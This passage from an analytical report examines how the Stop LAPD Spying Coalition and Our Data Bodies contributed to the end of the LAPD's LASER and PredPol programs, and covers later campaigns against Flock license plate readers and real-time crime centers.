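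The two statements could both be true if the free arrangement was ending. Moore's memo referred to a freeze on *new* agreements, and that freeze would have blocked a switch to a paid contract. The company's offer to the LAPD for 2020 would show whether the free arrangement was ending.

Even if PredPol carried a real cost in April 2020, the budget crisis would not fully explain why the LAPD dropped it, since the department could have cut something else if it thought the software essential. A year earlier, Moore had argued for keeping it. Since then, MuckRock had published internal audits showing that the LAPD struggled to measure the software's effect on crime, and the coalition had organized a letter from 450 academics rejecting the thinking behind it. Most likely, the pandemic determined when PredPol ended, and the weak evidence and criticism made it easy to give up. If so, organizing played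 a smaller and less certain part than it did in the end of LASER.

Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own explanation. Blaming the budget let the LAPD avoid conceding that its critics were right, and claiming a victory helps a volunteer group recruit. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against and found that owners had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers relied on public sources and suspected that some owners had unstated reasons, such as financial projections. The LAPD gave a financial reason for ending PredPol, so any unstated reason was more likely to be political.

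### The algorithmic ecology

In 2020, the coalition and the activist group Free Radicals published the "algorithmic ecology," a method they had developed while opposing PredPol in Skid Row. Organizers put an algorithm at the center of a diagram and map the institutions, interests and ideas around it. In Broken Pencil, the two groups list questions to ask, including who created the algorithm, who wrote the code, who benefits, and what ideology it upholds.

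Academics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), developed PredPol with the LAPD and then set up a company to sell it. UCLA was an early "lead investor," according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Predpol*. The LAPD was a customer for a product it had helped to develop. One of the company's founders, the UCLA anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, had also studied how well the system worked.

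This way of thinking gave the campaign targets outside the LAPD. At the April 2019 meeting, UCLA graduate students read a letter asking the commissioners to reject Brantingham's research, and the academics' letter followed that October. Both came before the method was published, so the diagram partly recorded what organizers were already doing. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor* (2021) announced a lawsuit to obtain Brantingham's emails with police, which the group had requested in July 2020. Other organizers have since used the method against Palantir, according to LSE's *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*.

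The method helps explain why ending a contract did not end the product. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing," and another company, SoundThinking, later absorbed it. But a diagram of connections does not show how much each one matters. UCLA's investment and the LAPD's cooperation both belong on the map, and organizers need other evidence to decide which to attack first. The mapping also has no natural stopping point, since almost any large institution in a city has some tie to its police.

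### What replaced the programs

The LAPD announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing the same month it dropped PredPol. It promised to "implement systems that measure results, improve efficiency, and provide overall accountability." The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition regards this as the old approach under a friendlier name. As evidence, it published an email that Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, sent to an LAPD deputy chief a month after LASER ended. Ferguson suggested a "predictive policing 2.0" with more emphasis on police accountability. He also told a technology vendor that such a product could work the same way but be "just pitched differently."

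Ferguson's emails show a proposal to rebrand, but not that the LAPD followed it. The department had said openly in April 2019 that it would keep using data to fight crime, and the coalition is right that it did. But it had stopped using the chronic offender lists and the PredPol boxes. Comparing stops in the former LASER Zones before and after the change would show how much difference this made to the people living there.

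*Automating Banishment* (2021), the coalition's next large report, shifted the focus from software to land. It built on the 2018 report and the algorithmic ecology to argue that data-driven policing serves real estate development and helps push poor people out. In an essay based on that work, the coalition also disputed the idea that the programs ignored race, quoting LASER's designers as proposing to target "areas where there is a higher percentage of African-American residents." The quotation is hard to reconcile with Moore's assurance about race, at least as a description of the designers' intentions. It does not prove that analysts later drew zones that way, since their instructions were to use gun and violent crime.

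### License plate readers and crime centers

In 2026 the coalition is campaigning against automated license plate readers, cameras that record passing cars and alert police to vehicles they are looking for. Its main target is Flock Safety, which has 138 pole-mounted cameras in Los Angeles. The coalition argues that Flock's data can reach immigration authorities through the same regional intelligence center that receives suspicious activity reports. That spring, the LAPD denied owning any Flock cameras, according to the local news site Knock LA. But the department could use their data, and residents of the wealthy neighborhood of Cheviot Hills had raised $200,000 to provide it with cameras.

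The LAPD's three-year agreement with Flock expired on July 11, 2026, and the department stopped working with Flock over concerns about how the company used the data. Fajardo (2026) reported in *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* that the pause came amid pressure from activists. Three days later, the police commissioners approved the Inspector General's recommendations to install no new plate readers and sign no new contracts for them until the city had heard from the public and reviewed its vendors.

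The LAPD still supports the use of license plate readers. Its chief, Jim McDonnell, called them "a very valuable investigative tool," according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). In two months of 2025, alerts from the readers led police to recover 337 stolen vehicles and make 74 arrests. These results are substantial, but they do not show how many of the cars police would have found without the alerts. Barajas's *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (2026) reported that on July 23 the department was negotiating a new contract with Flock. The LAPD wants stronger data protections, but a contract that included them would not satisfy the coalition, which wants the cameras removed.

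The Inspector General recommended that, if the LAPD keeps using plate readers, the commissioners be required to approve every agreement with a vendor, whatever it costs. This could matter beyond Flock, because a rule based on price could miss free agreements. The 2023 Flock agreement gave the LAPD data at no charge, and PredPol had once provided free software.

The coalition is now also campaigning against real-time crime centers, according to its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026). These are offices where police watch live information from sources such as street cameras, license plate readers and gunshot detectors. A coalition organizer told Knock LA that the LAPD would build 21 of them, one for each of its divisions, as the city prepares for the 2028 Olympics.

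## What did Our Data Bodies' research contribute to the organizing?

Our Data Bodies (ODB) studied public assistance, housing, employment, education and land use as well as criminal justice, a much wider subject than the two police programs the coalition fought. In Los Angeles, this research contributed to a way of teaching people about surveillance, though much of that teaching originally came from the coalition. The evidence that ODB's findings helped end LASER or PredPol is much weaker.

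### The interviews

Eubanks's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists a grant of $703,600 from the Digital Trust Foundation for July 2015 to June 2018. Eubanks and Gangadharan led the project with Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania. They planned participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help study it and then use what they learn. Their planned partner in Los Angeles was "Los Angeles Community Action Network/Stop LAPD Spying."

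So ODB's founders planned from the start to work with the coalition. This connects the organizations themselves, which makes it a stronger link than Saba's double affiliation in the 2017 conference program. But in the entry Eubanks describes only what the team intended to do, not how many interviews the coalition arranged or whether it received any of the money.

Gangadharan's *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*, from about 2019, puts the number of interviews at nearly 140, slightly above the 2018 count. The abstract by Petty and colleagues gives only a total for the three cities. An even split would mean about 45 people in Los Angeles, but the team may not have divided the interviews evenly.

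Most of the Los Angeles interviewees were homeless, in temporary encampments or in public housing, and many felt that welfare and social services watched everything they did. A public housing resident whom Gangadharan calls Mika described an annual review in which tenants have to "reassure them that you are poor and doing bad" to keep their homes. Mika thought the review kept people where they were. Tenants who must prove every year that they are still poor may see a better job as a threat to their housing. Still, a housing authority has good reason to check incomes, since it rarely has enough homes for everyone who qualifies.

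Petty and colleagues found similar experiences in all three cities. People had to trade personal data for basic necessities, and the data stayed with them. In Charlotte, an interviewee called Jill had pleaded guilty to writing worthless checks in 2003 and, almost 15 years later, could find only temporary and contract work. In Detroit, an interviewee called Bebop had been through a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff, all of it on record "for everybody to see." Detroit residents felt that lenders, and even the state, singled them out because they were in debt. The team also heard about families separated by prison, immigration detention, deportation or foster care.

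These accounts are good evidence of how data systems can hurt people, but not of how often they do. Petty and colleagues also write that data follows their interviewees for far longer than more advantaged people. That is plausible, but ODB chose marginalized neighborhoods, so its interviews alone cannot show this difference.

Gangadharan argues that people's main response was refusal. Some worked hard to correct wrong records, while others fed confusing data into the systems or left social media. "I don't think I've surrendered," said Sam, a Detroit resident. Petty and colleagues describe resignation as well as resistance, and Mika's case suggests why. A tenant can quit a social media site but can't skip the housing review without risking eviction, and needs other people's help to change the rules.

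### Power Not Paranoia

Power Not Paranoia is a way of teaching about surveillance that is meant to turn the fear of being watched into collective action. According to Allied Media Projects, by 2017 Saba had spent a year connecting conversations in the coalition, LA CAN and Skid Row while developing the framework. Saba therefore probably began in about 2016.

The framework became central to the teaching in ODB's workbook. Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues (2018) published the workbook, *Digital defense playbook*, in English and Spanish, with instructions for group activities, tip sheets and residents' stories. ODB had always intended to make such a workbook, and the 2015 grant included one for community organizing. It took shape in 2017, when Tamika Lewis, ODB's member in Charlotte, compiled quick tips on data and algorithms after attending a conference, inspired by what people in Charlotte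 had told the project.

The Playbook focuses on how people can discuss and confront data collection in ways that ease the emotional and physical toll of being profiled by police, welfare offices, hospitals and predatory businesses. It also focuses on how they can use those conversations to build collective strength. Tenants in Mika's position, for instance, might compare what the housing office asks each of them and how they feel about answering, then decide whether to challenge a question together. The attention to emotional harm fits what Saba told MIT CoLab in 2016 about healing as part of the coalition's work.

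The coalition was using the name before the Playbook existed. *Power Not Paranoia*, an outline that the user kmontenegro had posted on GitHub by May 23, 2016, is for a digital security workshop "prepared for the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition." It shows how one workshop under the name was supposed to run, though it is not a Playbook exercise.

The session starts with a discussion of risk, in which participants ask what they are protecting, from whom, and how. In a hypothetical case, volunteers who film officers at a march might want to keep their footage and the names of the people in it from the LAPD. The group then distinguishes privacy from anonymity. Privacy is freedom from interference in lawful private activity, and anonymity means hiding who did something that others can see. Filming at a march is not private, but a volunteer may still want to be anonymous.

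The outline then rates server-to-server encryption as "good" and end-to-end encryption as "better." With the first, a company that runs a server can still read the messages, while with the second only the sender and recipient can. One reason it gives for encrypting is to avoid "parallel construction," in which police learn something from a source they want to hide and then build a separate trail of evidence for court. Another is solidarity with other people who use secure communications. If only people with secrets encrypted their messages, using encryption would reveal that they had something to hide.

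Participants then look at messaging apps. The outline lists Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp as end-to-end encrypted. A commenter objected that Telegram was not, which is mostly right, because Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only in its optional secret chats. After a video on metadata, such as who messaged whom and when, the session covers screen locks, passwords and devices that imitate cell towers to identify nearby phones, and ends with next steps.

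This is quite different from Mika's problem. In April 2016, Khan said that most people he worked with "don't care much about encryption" because even physical privacy was out of their reach, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016). The workshop was probably more useful to organizers than to people living on the street. Although both groups used the name Power Not Paranoia, ODB's version dealt with a wider range of institutions, including the welfare office.

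### Influence in both directions

The clearest influence was the coalition's on ODB. The coalition had a Power Not Paranoia workshop by May 2016, ODB used the name at the Allied Media Conference in 2017, and the Playbook followed in 2018. Allied Media Projects also credits conversations in the coalition and Skid Row, and as ODB's sponsor it has little reason to exaggerate what ODB owed to others. But ODB's grant began in July 2015, so Saba may have been working for both groups while developing the framework, and some of the ideas could have come from ODB's own interviews.

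The groups' methods were similar too. ODB calls its approach "storytelling as research," according to InterAccess. Khan calls the coalition's organizers "storytellers" and tells residents that an algorithm is like a milkshake maker, because people throw things in, something else comes out, and everyone forgets the ingredients. The Playbook also relies on everyday analogies. The coalition was holding street conversations and focus groups about four years before ODB's grant, so it did not learn this from ODB. ODB may have learned it from the coalition, but many popular educators work this way.

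It is harder to show that ODB taught the coalition in return. On April 20, 2019, the coalition held a youth workshop on the surveillance of communities of color and a digital security training at LA CAN. MediaJustice, which co-hosted the event, describes it as part of the coalition's "Power Not Paranoia" series. The organizers could have used the Playbook, which was available by then, but MediaJustice does not mention it or ODB. The event also took place ten days after the LAPD decided to end LASER, so it could not have affected that decision, although PredPol continued for another year.

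The most promising link between the research and the campaign dates from April 2016, when The Intercept reported that the coalition was interviewing people on public benefits and requesting records about how closely programs involving the Department of Children and Family Services monitored them. The coalition was also trying to find out what information the LAPD's prediction programs used. The benefits interviews may well have been part of ODB's research, since ODB's grant was nine months old, public assistance was one of its topics, and the coalition was its intended partner in Los Angeles. If they were, the same small group of organizers was doing ODB's research while starting to investigate predictive policing, and could easily have carried questions from one to the other.

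The Intercept does not mention ODB, so this remains an inference. Even if it is right, the interviews may have contributed more to a different campaign, against what the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition calls the family policing system. The coalition has published a report on that system, whose title accuses the children's department of "dividing and conquering families." Foster care and family separation were among ODB's main themes, but neither LASER nor PredPol involved them.

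### ODB's findings and the case against the programs

The coalition's 2018 report on predictive policing would have been a natural place to use ODB's findings, but The Intercept (2018) does not mention ODB in describing what the report drew on. The coalition's short history credits the report with helping to frame its campaign and does not mention ODB either. These omissions are weak evidence that the report didn't use ODB's findings, since a news story or a short history can easily leave out a source that a report acknowledges in its notes.

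The dates do not settle the question either. The coalition published its report in May 2018, and the London School of Economics added ODB's report, *Reclaiming our data*, to its online library that August. Its full title also names Detroit, which would have made it less useful in an argument about Los Angeles. But Saba could have passed on what the Los Angeles interviewees were saying long before ODB published anything.

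Both groups wrote about a "feedback loop," but they meant different things by it. The coalition was describing police data, while Petty and colleagues meant a cycle of injustice that damages people's livelihoods, as when an old conviction keeps someone out of steady work. The phrase was already common in criticism of predictive policing, so its appearance in both reports is very weak evidence that either group took it from the other.

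ODB's findings would have been of little use in the coalition's lawsuit over the LASER records, since a tenant's experience of a housing review has no bearing on whether a city must release documents. The coalition, not ODB, was among the main presenters at the July 2018 hearing on data-driven policing. Its speakers may have used what they had learned through ODB, but that would be hard to separate from what they already knew from Skid Row.

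### Could interviews discredit an algorithm?

Even if the coalition had used every interview, accounts of welfare, housing and policing could have done little to show that a police program was faulty. For instance, it took an audit to expose that some stations ignored LASER's points system. A resident whom officers kept stopping could not have known this.

ODB's defenders can reply that the project had a different purpose. Gangadharan and colleagues hoped the Playbook would help organizations and community members "understand and address the impact of data-based technologies." On that view, ODB should be judged by whether residents who took part understood more and did more afterward, not by whether its interviews did an auditor's job. This is a good reply, but it makes ODB's contribution harder to demonstrate, because holding many interviews or workshops does not show that anyone acted differently.

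Residents' questions can also lead to documents that discredit a program. In the Khan and Ugarte interview, Khan recalls that the coalition began its predictive policing project by bringing people together, without lawyers, to ask where the money came from, who staffed the program, how it affected the community and who else was working with the police. The group then requested the LAPD's grant proposal.

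Khan credits this to the coalition's collective learning and doesn't mention ODB. Saba had probably been connecting conversations in Skid Row for about a year when the coalition requested the LASER records in May 2017, so some of the people asking questions may have come through ODB's interviews or workshops. Attendance records from 2016 and 2017, or interviews with the people who drafted the request, could show whether they did.
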